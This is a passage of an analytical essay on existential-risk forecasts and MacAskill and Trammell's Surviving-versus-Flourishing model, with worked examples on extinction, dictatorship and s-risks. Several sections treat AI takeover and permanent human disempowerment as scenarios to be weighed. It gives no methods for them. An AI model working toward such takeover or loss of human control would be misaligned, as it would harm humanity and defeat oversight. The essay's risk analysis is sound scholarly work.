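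In the same survey, around 70% of respondents thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. Fewer than half said the same about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These are ratings of concern, not probabilities, so they can't be added to the 10%. A person may be concerned about something because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

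The Forecasting Research Institute also has newer results, but they concern mass death rather than extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's expert panel from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. It described two scenarios for 2030, one in which AI is a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

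| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% in the bottom row equals the AI researchers' latest median, but the two figures are for different events. Of the two, only AI Impacts' figure could cover a permanent AI takeover that killed no one, and only the institute's would cover an AI-designed virus that killed a billion people and then died out.

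The experts also gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. Experts in the 2022 tournament had said 20%. The lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the institute asked a different group and added the condition about AI progress.

The institute also asked experts about authoritarian government. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040, which would still be far from a permanent world dictatorship.

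### What each estimate covers

The table shows which outcomes would count towards each estimate. Disempowerment and dictatorship are assumed to be permanent, to waste most of humanity's potential, and to come about without any deaths. In the pleasant but poor future, people are free and happy but only ever achieve about 5% of what they could have.

| Estimate | Result | Extinction | Disempowerment | Dictatorship | Pleasant but poor future |
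|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe this century (2020) | About 1 in 6 | Included | Included | Included | Unclear |
| Tournament, extinction by 2100 (2022) | Experts 6%, superforecasters 1% | Included | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Tournament, catastrophe by 2100 (2022) | Experts 20%, superforecasters 9% | Included | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Metaculus, extinction (quoted in 2025) | About 4% | Included | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
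| AI researchers, general wording (2023) | Median 5% | Included | Included | Unclear | Excluded |
| AI researchers, loss of control (2023) | Median 10% | Included | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| AI researchers, 100 years (2023) | Median 5% | Included | Included | Unclear | Excluded |
| AI researchers, "extremely bad" effect (2023) | Median 5% | Included | Unclear | Unclear | Excluded |
| AI researchers, general wording (December 2024) | Median 10% | Included | Included | Unclear | Excluded |
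| Expert panel, AI catastrophe by 2100 (2026) | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Included | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

It is unclear whether the general wording covers dictatorship, because one human would still hold power. The loss-of-control wording excludes a dictatorship in which AI systems do exactly what the dictator tells them, because the AI is still under human control.

Ord's estimate may include the pleasant but poor future, depending on the baseline and on whether people could still change course. The other published estimates probably exclude this future, even if it would be an existential catastrophe.

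### Using the figures to estimate Surviving

In his August 2025 summary, MacAskill wrote that most people think we are much more likely than not to Survive this century. In support, he cited three of these numbers, which were extinction estimates of about 4% from Metaculus and 1% from the superforecasters, and Ord's 16% estimate of total existential risk. He italicized "extinction", signaling that the figures differ in scope. But none of them is an estimate of failing to Survive, which in the same summary means getting locked into a future of almost no value.

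One person's estimates should put existential catastrophe as the most likely of the three, and failing to Survive as at least as likely as extinction. Extinction is usually a way of failing to Survive, unless it leaves valuable AI successors. A future locked in at almost no value also fails to Survive, and is normally an existential catastrophe. But some existential catastrophes still count as Surviving, such as a dictatorship worth 3% of the best feasible future.

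Suppose someone assigns a 1% chance to extinction, 5% to an AI takeover that leaves people alive in an otherwise worthless future, and 10% to a permanent dictatorship worth 3% of the best feasible future. They would agree with the superforecasters that the risk of extinction is 1%, and with Ord that the risk of existential catastrophe is about 16%. Their chance of Surviving would be 94%, which appears in neither source.

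The superforecasters' 1% and Ord's 16% come from different people, and the superforecasters might think Ord too pessimistic about everything. The 15-point difference is therefore not an estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe with survivors. The comparison also doesn't show that Ord considers the same disaster sixteen times as likely as the superforecasters do. Nor does a low figure for extinction show that Surviving is likely. Someone could put extinction at 1% and a worthless takeover with human survivors at 30%, which would leave a 69% chance of Surviving.

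The confusion of scope doesn't undermine MacAskill's claim that Surviving is likely. If we treat each figure as the whole risk of failing to Survive, the chance of Surviving is 96% using the Metaculus figure, 99% using the superforecasters' and 84% using Ord's. The two extinction forecasts leave out some ways of failing, but those would have to add more than 16 percentage points to the Metaculus figure, or 19 to the superforecasters', to bring the chance of Surviving below 80%. Ord's estimate includes most of what they leave out and is still only about one in six. However, the choice between 84% and 99% greatly changes how much more important Flourishing appears.

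The AI surveys give this claim weaker support. MacAskill writes in his full essay that the view that Surviving is more than 80% likely seems to be widely held, and in a footnote he cites the tournament and the survey by Grace and colleagues. Their medians of 5% and 10% are consistent with that view. But the survey covers only disasters caused by AI, and according to Portfolio, about a quarter of the researchers in the latest round put the risk at 25% or more. Those who had a worthless future in mind would put the chance of Surviving at 75% or less. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people with a very high "p(doom)".

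### What "p(doom)" leaves out

People often give a figure for "p(doom)", the probability of doom, without saying what they mean by doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that the word can mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. It lists estimates from eleven well-known people, ranging from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, but doesn't specify next to each number which of these outcomes it refers to.

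Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appears in that list at 10–25%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes p(doom) as the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, and quotes the interview behind his figure. In that interview, Amodei gave the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He said this combined the risk of a fault in the AI model with the risk of something going wrong with people, organisations and nation states. A war or a dictatorship in which every AI system obeyed its owner might well count, even if most people survived. His figure is therefore not an estimate of extinction, and it isn't limited to loss of control.

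Survey results can change in the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that AI researchers put the "extinction risk" within 100 years at a mean of 14.4%, but the 100-year wording they answered also includes severe disempowerment. The mistake is easy to make because Grace and colleagues themselves present these answers under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?"

The term p(doom) reached a wider audience in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that questions about p(doom) were rising. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gave a more precise estimate than most, a chance of more than 10% that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026)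 gives his estimate correctly in the article but changes the period to "this decade" in the summary at the top, which makes the deadline several years earlier.

In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The headline is about extinction, but people could lose control irreversibly and still survive for a very long time.

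The different meanings matter less when everyone in a group has answered the same question. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* discusses two surveys under the label p(doom). In a 2022 survey, experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.1% to 100%. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, a quarter put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The spread within each survey supports him, although some of the disagreement in the later one may be about what counts as disempowerment. Any difference between the two surveys could simply reflect the different questions.

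## Comparing surviving and flourishing in one model

To compare work on survival with work on flourishing, MacAskill and Trammell model the expected value of the future as roughly S × F. S is the probability of Surviving this century, and F is the expected value of the future if we do Survive.

To see where this product comes from, give total extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and let N be the expected value of the future if we fail to Survive. Then

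EV = S × F + (1 − S) × N

Failing to Survive means ending up with a future worth almost nothing, so N is close to zero and only S × F remains.

In Forethought's supplement to the series, MacAskill and Trammell simplify in two more ways. As longtermists, they leave out any value before 2100, because they expect far more to be at stake afterwards. They also assume that nothing we do now affects the chance of surviving *after* 2100. That chance then multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, so it can't change which option is best.

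A reader of MacAskill's launch post objected that surviving this century isn't enough, because the risk must also stay low permanently. He replied that high risk in later centuries reduces the value of Surviving and of Flourishing equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. That is right, but the model leaves out some projects, such as work that makes extinction less likely in the 2150s. This work raises neither S, which only covers survival to 2100, nor F, which assumes survival after that. MacAskill thinks it would look more like work on Flourishing.

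### The published ratio

MacAskill's main example has S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, which gives an expected value of 0.08. If we eliminated the whole risk of failing to Survive, S would rise to 1 and the expected value to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. If we instead made sure that every future in which we Survive was as good as the best feasible one, F would rise to 1 and the expected value to 0.8, a gain of 0.72. That is 36 times as much. In general,

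Gain from solving survival = (1 − S) × F

Gain from solving flourishing = S × (1 − F)

Ratio = S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F)

The ratio is greater than 1 whenever S is greater than F. This is why MacAskill could tell a critic on LessWrong that, with Flourishing at 10%, his argument about scale holds as long as existential risk this century is below 90%.

Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good in this example as eliminating the risk of failing to Survive. One reader inferred from the model that a substantial increase in extinction risk could be worthwhile if it improved the future enough. With the published numbers, lowering S from 0.8 to 0.7 would be worthwhile if it raised F above about 11.4%. But the model covers only the value of the long-run future, and MacAskill says that people have other important moral reasons to prevent catastrophes, such as not wanting everyone they love to die.

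Small changes in S and F can change the ratio enormously. The supplement gives three pairs of values, which MacAskill and Trammell consider a reasonable range. It compares the two problems in two ways.

| S | F | Ratio if each rises by one percentage point | Ratio if each shortfall falls by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

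They prefer the last column, which uses the formula above, and put the ratio at around 100 after allowing for their uncertainty. For the main example, comparing percentage points gives a ratio of 8 instead of 36. The two ratios differ because F has 90 points left to gain and S only 20, so 1% of the shortfall is 0.9 points of F but only 0.2 points of S. We can't tell from either method whether the two improvements would be equally difficult.

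"Solving" flourishing is also very demanding, because raising F to 1 would mean making a one-in-ten-thousand success the expected outcome. The gain of 0.72 is the size of the loss, not an estimate of what anyone could achieve.

### The same world under four definitions

We can see how much the ratio depends on the definition of survival by changing only the definition. Suppose there are five possible futures.

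| Future | Probability | Value | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Valueless AI takeover | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent dictatorship | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasant but poor future | 50% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Great future | 10% | 0.6 | 0.06 |

The expected value is 0.08, the same as in MacAskill's example. These numbers are invented, but they roughly fit his view that we will probably Survive and then fall far short of the best.

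Someone who counts only extinction as a failure to survive would put S at 0.96. F is then 0.08 / 0.96, or about 0.083. Solving survival would gain only 0.0033, because it would replace a 4% chance of extinction with a 4% chance of an average surviving future, and most surviving futures in this example are poor. Solving flourishing would gain 0.88. The next table widens the definition of failure one future at a time.

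| What counts as failing to survive | S | F | Gain from solving survival | Gain from solving flourishing | Larger problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 0.96 | 0.083 | 0.0033 | 0.88 | Flourishing, 264 to 1 |
| Extinction and AI takeover | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | Flourishing, 36 to 1 |
| Extinction, AI takeover and dictatorship | 0.60 | 0.133 | 0.053 | 0.52 | Flourishing, 9.75 to 1 |
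| Everything except the great future | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.04 | Survival, 13 to 1 |

Flourishing goes from being 264 times as large a problem as survival to being one-thirteenth as large, even though the probability and value of every future stay the same. The comparison also shifts if we measure the value of a percentage point of each. The ratio of flourishing to survival then falls from 11.5 to 8 and then to 4.5, and in the last row a point of survival is worth almost six times as much as a point of flourishing.

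In the last row, the simple product no longer gives the right answer. S × F is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, but the expected value is still 0.08. The missing 0.02 comes from the pleasant future, which this definition counts as a failure although it is worth something. We have to restore the term that MacAskill and Trammell dropped:

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.022 = 0.08

Here 0.022 is the average value of the failed futures. Solving survival raises the expected value from 0.08 to 0.6, a gain of 0.52. Solving flourishing makes the great future worth 1 but does not change the pleasant one, so the expected value rises only to 0.12.

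### What a particular project is worth

Now suppose that a project to prevent coups moves one percentage point of probability from the dictatorship to the great future. It raises the expected value by

0.01 × (0.6 − 0) = 0.006

This is true under all four definitions, which only change how we describe the gain. If dictatorship counts as surviving, S stays the same and F rises. If dictatorship counts as a failure but the pleasant future doesn't, S rises from 0.60 to 0.61, and F rises from 0.133 to 0.141 because great futures make up a larger share of the surviving ones. If only the great future counts as surviving, S rises from 0.10 to 0.11 and F stays the same.

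The value of preventing a catastrophe depends heavily on what happens instead. Someone who counts dictatorship as a failure might multiply the project's one-point increase in S by an F of 0.133 and get 0.0013, less than a quarter of the right answer. That calculation assumes that people who escape the dictatorship get an average surviving future, which is usually the pleasant but poor one. A project that replaced the dictatorship with the pleasant future would be worth 0.0004, one-fifteenth as much as one that led to the great future.

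Cost also matters. Suppose spending $10 million on preventing pandemics moves 0.02 percentage points of probability from extinction to the other four futures, in proportion to how likely they are. This adds about 0.000017 in expected value. Spending the same amount on preventing coups moves 0.002 percentage points from the dictatorship to the great future, which adds 0.000012. The pandemic project adds more value for the same money, even though flourishing is the larger problem by 264 to 1 when only extinction counts as failure.

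The ratio compares two large bundles of problems, but nobody can fund a whole bundle. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader asked Moorhouse whether longtermists should radically cut investment in reducing biological and nuclear risks. That depends on how much good the last million dollars in those fields did and how much good it would do elsewhere, which can't be worked out from a ratio of 36. The statement for the EA Forum's debate week, given in *Announcing*, was better in this respect because it was about work "on the margin", but it was still about two bundles.

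### Which worlds does survival work save?

MacAskill and Trammell recognise that saving the world may not lead to an average future. If you prevent a catastrophe, you are probably in a world where catastrophes were likely, and such a world may be badly run in other ways.

They illustrate this with two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, Flourishing is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, Flourishing is 1% and the risk is 38%. Suppose you learn that a catastrophe would have happened if you hadn't stopped it. This was 19 times as likely in the badly run state, so there is now a 95% chance that you are in that state. Expected Flourishing is

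0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

MacAskill and Trammell compare this with an initial 10% and conclude that raising S would be about a fifth as valuable as it seemed. Under their own definition of F, the drop is slightly larger, because F starts at about 12% rather than 10% once we count survival as evidence that the world is well run.

The argument depends on danger and bad government going together. A commenter under the launch post doubted this, because competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also driven much of human progress. The commenter's concern was that a world under one all-powerful government might be more likely to survive but less likely to flourish. MacAskill replied that past success is a poor guide to a world with advanced AI. Being good at scientific and economic discovery used to give a society a great advantage, but he expects this to matter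 much less once those discoveries have been made. He was torn about whether centralised or decentralised power would be better.

The supplement gives another reason why the correlation might go the other way. If very capable AI needs little computing power, dangerous systems will arrive sooner, which makes AI takeover more likely. But each unit of computing power could then also produce more value, so preventing a takeover would save a better future. MacAskill and Trammell think the argument about badly run worlds is stronger, but they call this debatable. Their example is a useful warning against multiplying by the average F, but the factor of five comes entirely from numbers they made up.

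### Is the moving boundary a fair objection?

One could defend the model by arguing that a clear definition isn't flawed just because other definitions would give other answers. MacAskill and Trammell fix the boundary in advance at 0.1 percentage points from zero, so anyone who follows their rule gets one ratio for each set of beliefs about the world. In the example with five futures, the dictatorship is worth nothing, so the rule counts it as a failure and the ratio is 9.75.

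But even when we keep to the rule, the ratio can jump. Suppose the dictatorship is worth 0.2% of the best feasible future instead of nothing. The expected value of the future rises slightly, from 0.08 to 0.0804. But humanity now counts as Surviving under the dictatorship, so S rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the ratio from 9.75 to about 36, yet preventing the dictatorship is worth almost the same as before. Fewer futures would be close enough to the threshold for Survival for this to matter if futures clustered near zero and near the best, but *Against Maxipok* disputes that they do.

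The rule is also harder to follow than it looks. Someone who uses a forecast of human extinction for S but counts AI takeover as a survival problem has used two boundaries in one calculation.

MacAskill and Trammell noticed a version of this problem. They measure value by the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe, and they think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of space if we didn't. A worthless AI civilisation that spread through space would then displace aliens who might have created something good. Its value would be clearly negative instead of close to zero, so humanity would have Survived under a literal reading of the definition.

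Suppose we expect a future worth 10 and the best feasible one is worth 100, before we allow for aliens. Suppose also that if we weren't there, aliens would use half of our resources, and would use them as well as we would. If we are there, the two civilisations split equally any resources they both want. Our future then displaces 2.5 units of alien value. Its net value falls to 7.5 and that of the best feasible future to 97.5, so F falls from 10% to about 7.7%. A worthless AI civilisation would displace the same 2.5 units and create nothing, so its value would be about −2.6%. That is far outside the near-zero range, so preventing AI takeover would become work on Flourishing.

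They reject this result because they don't want to make Flourishing look more important just by moving work on AI takeover into that category. They suggest measuring value from a different zero point, a universe in which worthless AI has taken over and spread, so that AI takeover again counts as a failure to Survive. This repair is reasonable, but it shows that they choose the boundary partly to keep familiar AI takeover scenarios on the survival side. They don't make a similar effort to decide where preventing a dictatorship should go.

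A more general defence is that the model was meant to draw attention to a loss that people overlook. MacAskill doesn't claim that the ratio settles what anyone should do, and he and Trammell argue for a mix of work on both problems. We can judge whether they are right about the overlooked loss by adding up the losses in the five futures without dividing them into survival and flourishing. Each loss is the probability of the future times the amount by which its value falls short of 1.

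| Future | Share of possible value lost |
|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.04 |
| Valueless AI takeover | 0.16 |
| Permanent dictatorship | 0.20 |
| Pleasant but poor future | 0.48 |
| Great future | 0.04 |

The total loss is 0.92, and more than half of it comes from the pleasant future, which people are least likely to worry about. This supports MacAskill's main point under any definition of survival, but it relies on valuing the pleasant future at only 0.04. If that future were worth 0.9, as someone with more easygoing values might think, it would account for a loss of 0.05, and the dictatorship would be the largest source of loss.

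### Neglectedness and tractability

Besides scale, MacAskill and Trammell consider *neglectedness*, or how few people and resources are already devoted to a problem, and *tractability*, or how much progress additional work would make. They guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving and 10 to 100 times less tractable. They say these factors roughly cancel, so the comparison depends mainly on scale. The scale ratios above range from 264 to 1 in one direction to 13 to 1 in the other.

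However, neglectedness and tractability also depend on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose the world spends 100 units of money a year on the five futures: 20 on preventing extinction, 70 on preventing AI takeover, 7 on preventing dictatorship, 2 on turning pleasant futures into great ones and 1 on making great futures even better.

| What counts as failing to survive | Spent on survival | Spent on flourishing |
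|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 20 | 80 |
| Extinction and AI takeover | 90 | 10 |
| Extinction, AI takeover and dictatorship | 97 | 3 |
| Everything except the great future | 99 | 1 |

On the narrowest definition, flourishing gets four times as much money as survival. On the widest it gets one ninety-ninth as much.

Tractability changes because the same gain is a larger share of a smaller problem. The coup project's gain of 0.006 equals about 0.7% of the flourishing problem when only extinction counts as failure, and about 0.8% when AI takeover counts as well. If dictatorship also counts, the gain equals about 11% of the survival problem. If the pleasant future counts too, it equals about 1.2%. Multiplying the size of the problem by the share solved gives 0.006 every time. The choice of boundary therefore does no harm if we adjust all the factors together, but it does if someone changes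 the scale and keeps estimates of neglectedness and tractability that belong to a different boundary.

MacAskill's case for neglectedness shows signs of this. He argues that most people strongly want to Survive, so society will probably spend much more on survival as the dangers become obvious. The United States government values preventing one death at around $10 million. For a population of roughly 340 million, that implies a willingness to pay about $3.4 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of everyone dying, and MacAskill puts the figure at over $1 trillion. He doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but he takes it as evidence of a huge hidden demand.

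Two participants in Tremlett's symposium doubted this figure means much. Christopher Clay suspected it reflects a government's wish to avoid blame more than what the public wants, and noted that society spends much more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Tremlett thought officials designed the number for much smaller decisions, and that we can't extend it to the end of humanity.

The figure also measures how much people want to avoid dying, which is not the same as avoiding a near-zero future. People would pay a great deal to prevent an AI takeover that killed everyone, even if the AI systems went on to build a valuable civilisation and humanity therefore counted as having Survived. They might pay much less to prevent a takeover that kept them comfortable and wasted the rest of the universe, although that would count as a failure to Survive. MacAskill and Trammell also acknowledge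 that many people want to avoid authoritarian rule, which they usually place under Flourishing. They answer that we should compare the best opportunities within each area, and that some of these are still very neglected. This is a good answer, but it supports comparing projects instead of areas.

Tyler John raised a different doubt in the symposium. In a deliberately cynical simplification, he described attempts to change the long-run course of civilisation as long-term power grabs by people with particular values. Powerful people are always competing for influence, so on this view the field is crowded. He thought the neglected opportunities were those that wouldn't shift any power until the distant future, because few people compete for power that far ahead.

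MacAskill and Trammell think that if their case for Flourishing fails, it will probably fail on tractability. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research without anyone else's agreement, but setting rules about the rights of AI systems or the ownership of other star systems requires laws, often international ones. Some of these questions will also arise only once AI is very advanced. Early work may turn out to be irrelevant by then, and there may not be time to build a new field before that point.

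This contrast is clearest if AI takeover is classed as a threat to survival and dictatorship as a threat to flourishing. If survival means only avoiding total extinction, most alignment research counts as work on flourishing, so flourishing has plenty of technical projects that a single funder can support. If survival includes avoiding dictatorship, securing it also requires laws and political agreement.

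They also have reasons for optimism. Ten years ago they were very sceptical that anyone could make progress on AI takeover, and there were hardly any organisations to fund. That changed with research and new organisations, and they expect the same could happen with Flourishing. They also argue that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of about 100. If doubling the resources normally solves a tenth of a problem, solving that tenth of a problem ten times less tractable would take about 1,000 times the resources. But they estimate that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than Surviving. If it is 100 times less tractable, 1,000 times the resources would solve only about 1% of the problem.

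Andreas Mogensen suggested that the gap might be that large because improvements to values and institutions may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though neither gave a calculation.

### When surviving makes things worse

So far, every future in the model has had a value of at least zero, but some futures could be much worse than that. *S-risks*, which MacAskill places under Flourishing, are risks of futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale, for example if a civilisation created vast numbers of digital minds and treated them cruelly.

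MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive. If it is negative, raising S can make the future worse. Suppose that, of the five futures, only extinction and AI takeover count as failures to survive, and that the dictatorship is as bad as the best feasible future is good, so its value is −1. The expected value of the future then falls from 0.08 to −0.12, and F is −0.12 / 0.8 = −0.15. Eliminating extinction and AI takeover, and spreading their probability over the other three futures in proportion to how likely each already was, lowers the expected value further, to −0.15, because the dictatorship becomes more likely.

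The ratio becomes useless before F turns negative. As the value of the dictatorship falls from 0 towards −0.4, F and the gain from solving survival both fall towards zero, so the ratio grows without limit. At −0.4 the ratio is undefined, and below that it is negative and no longer measures how much more important one problem is than the other.

Preventing extinction can still be good when F is negative. If someone prevents extinction in a way that leads to the great future, each percentage point is still worth 0.006. Preventing extinction is harmful when it saves an *average* future and the average is bad. MacAskill and Trammell note that F could also be positive overall but negative in the worlds where someone prevents a catastrophe, because dangerous worlds may also have more threats and cruelty. Preventing the catastrophe would then be bad in expectation, even for someone who thinks the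 future as a whole will be better than extinction.

A commenter under the launch post argued that promoting flourishing is the safer choice, since survival is good only if the future is. One example the commenter gave was wild animals, many of which may have bad lives that nobody knows how to improve. MacAskill agreed with the general point, but he expects wild animals to be a tiny fraction of the future population. Digital beings could live in many more environments, so he thinks our solar system alone could contain over a billion times as many of them as wild animals. Another commenter replied that reliably good ways to promote flourishing are hard to find, and that preventing extinction often looks like one of the most reliable things we can do.

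How much s-risks matter also depends on how we weigh suffering against happiness. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who took part in the symposium, thinks that creating a happy person doesn't benefit anyone, but that we should make life go well for those who will exist anyway. On his view, preventing extinction mainly helps the billions of people alive today, while improving the future could help far more beings. Someone who agrees with him can't use the model as it stands, because it treats a future full of new happy lives as much better than an empty one.

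MacAskill estimates in draft work that suffering should get around 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. Though he says he is far from certain, he still suspects that trying to achieve very good futures is usually a higher priority than preventing terrible ones. His reasons are that he expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones, and that ways to reduce s-risks are hard to find. Moorhouse explained that the series left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because he or MacAskill thinks they are very unlikely or not worth attention. But a small chance of such a future could greatly reduce F. In the original example, moving 2 percentage points of probability from the dictatorship to a future worth −4 would cancel the entire expected value of 0.08.

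## What the cases share, and proposals for clearer terms

To make the definitions easier to compare, the table below gives each future an exact but invented value. Suppose all these futures are permanent, and that we currently expect a future worth 8% of the best feasible one. The expected-value column applies Greaves's test, and the last column applies MacAskill and Trammell's near-zero threshold.

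| Future | Value | Human extinction only | Bostrom | Expected value | Surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 3% | Not a catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if α is 50%, not if it is 90% | Humanity Survives |
| AI takeover: empty machines | 0% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Humanity does not Survive |
| AI takeover: valuable successors | 50% | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Humanity Survives |
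| AI takeover: comfortable disempowerment | 0.05% | Not a catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Humanity does not Survive |
| Pleasant but poor future | 5% | Not a catastrophe | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Humanity Survives |

The definitions agree only about the empty machines. They disagree about the dictatorship because one compares it with everyone being dead, another with the best future we could have had, another with the future we expected, and another with a future worth nothing. Valuable successors are a catastrophe only if it matters that the survivors are human. Comfortable disempowerment is not extinction, because people are still alive, but it is a catastrophe by the other three definitions because the AI systems waste nearly everything else. The pleasant future is a catastrophe only by Bostrom's definition, because he compares it with the best possible future.

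### Four questions behind two words

Much of this disagreement arises because "surviving" and "flourishing" run together four separate questions:

- Does anyone exist?
- Who is in control?
- Can the outcome be reversed?
- How good is it?

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. The valuable successors exist and live well, but humans are extinct and so control nothing. Under the dictatorship, billions of people exist, but a single person controls their future. In the pleasant future, people exist, govern themselves and enjoy their lives, so whether it is a disaster depends on whether they can still change course and how much better things could have been.

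An event could greatly reduce expected value without having permanent effects, as Greaves shows with an example she admits is unrealistic. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, this could reduce expected value as much as human extinction would, so a definition based only on expected value would count it as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests that we might add a condition of permanence to exclude such cases, because the disasters people actually worry about lower the value of the whole future.

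Her approach also helps with a dictatorship that unexpectedly falls, because we can call the takeover an existential catastrophe and the escape an existential eucatastrophe. Given what people knew at the time, preventing the takeover was still worth almost any sacrifice, even though its effects turned out far milder than they feared.

MacAskill's accounts of Surviving involve all four questions (existence, control, reversibility and quality), because they mention extinction, disempowerment, lock-in and near-zero value. Flourishing is then whatever remains. The four activities he suggested during the EA Forum's debate week separate existence, control and quality much better, but they don't cover reversibility.

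### Should extinction have its own name?

The simplest proposal is to say "extinction risk" when we mean extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend this because "existential risk" is jargon and everyone understands "extinction". They add that the definitions usually agree on whether something is an existential risk, so most conversations don't need the harder term.

This is easy, but it only works if people also stop saying "extinction" when they mean something broader. Reports have already presented survey answers about extinction *or* severe disempowerment as answers about "extinction risk". Speakers also have to say whose extinction they mean, since participants in the debate week voted differently depending on whether surviving machines counted as "us".

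A more ambitious reform would be to stop grouping extinction with permanent stagnation. People with almost any moral outlook have a reason to prevent extinction, if only because everyone alive would die. But a civilisation that lives contentedly on Earth and never develops the most advanced technology is a terrible loss only if it matters greatly that many more good lives could have existed. When campaigners group the two, a listener who rejects that moral view may conclude that the case for preventing extinction depends on it too.

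That is a good argument for treating contented stagnation separately, but it doesn't justify a line between extinction and everything else. Bostrom's stagnation class also includes a collapse after which people live in poverty for the rest of history, which nearly everyone would want to prevent. His flawed realisations range from vast cruelty to blissful worlds that lack one ingredient of value. People also disagree about whether extinction is always bad. Bostrom accepts that certain extinctions would be relatively harmless under some theories of value, but still counts them as existential catastrophes. The support a project can attract therefore depends more on the particular outcome it would prevent than on that outcome's class.

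### Should the definition leave out values?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the usual definitions tie the study of existential risk to one group's values. They call the dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three parts of it. *Transhumanism* is the view that there is value in humans becoming something greater than human. *Total utilitarianism* is the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing, so extra happy people make the world better. *Strong longtermism* is the view that, in at least some situations, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the distant future.

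Cremer and Kemp's clearest example compares a nuclear war that soon kills everyone with a billion years in which people live sustainably and as equals but make no major technological progress. Both are existential catastrophes on Bostrom's definition. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it strange to treat them as morally equivalent.

Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its results. Total utilitarians must be a smaller group. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. That survey didn't measure how many people would accept the association's ideas, which Cremer and Kemp say nobody knows. They grant that an unrepresentative view can still be correct, but they worry that a small group with wealthy backers and access to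 governments could decide which futures count as disasters and then recommend harmful responses.

They propose separating the study of extinction and global catastrophes from two kinds of ethics. *Extinction ethics* asks what would be good or bad about extinction, and *existential ethics* asks what is good or bad about different forms of society. Researchers could then estimate how likely a nuclear war is to kill everyone, or how long a regime with AI police would last, without first agreeing on what an ideal civilisation looks like.

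Greaves considers a related idea, a purely descriptive definition of "existential catastrophe" that makes no reference to good or bad. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her in correspondence that this might have advantages. It might make the subject easier to discuss in scientific settings, which discourage value judgements, and disagreements about values would affect it differently.

Greaves doubts that either consideration favours the change. Scientists can use an evaluative concept to choose what to study and then study it in neutral terms. A descriptive definition also wouldn't remove moral disagreement. People who agree that existential catastrophes are terrible by definition, but disagree about which events qualify, might instead agree on the events and disagree about how bad they would be. She sees no clear reason to think that either argument would be more productive. The only purely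 descriptive definitions she knows of are based on extinction, and they leave out the dictatorship.

In practice, Greaves's position isn't far from Cremer and Kemp's, because both allow neutral research on particular dangers. Cremer and Kemp's objection also applies more strongly to Bostrom's definition than to hers. Bostrom's classification builds in technological maturity, whereas Greaves's formula leaves open what counts as value, so someone who thinks a peaceful low-technology world would lose little can say it isn't a catastrophe.

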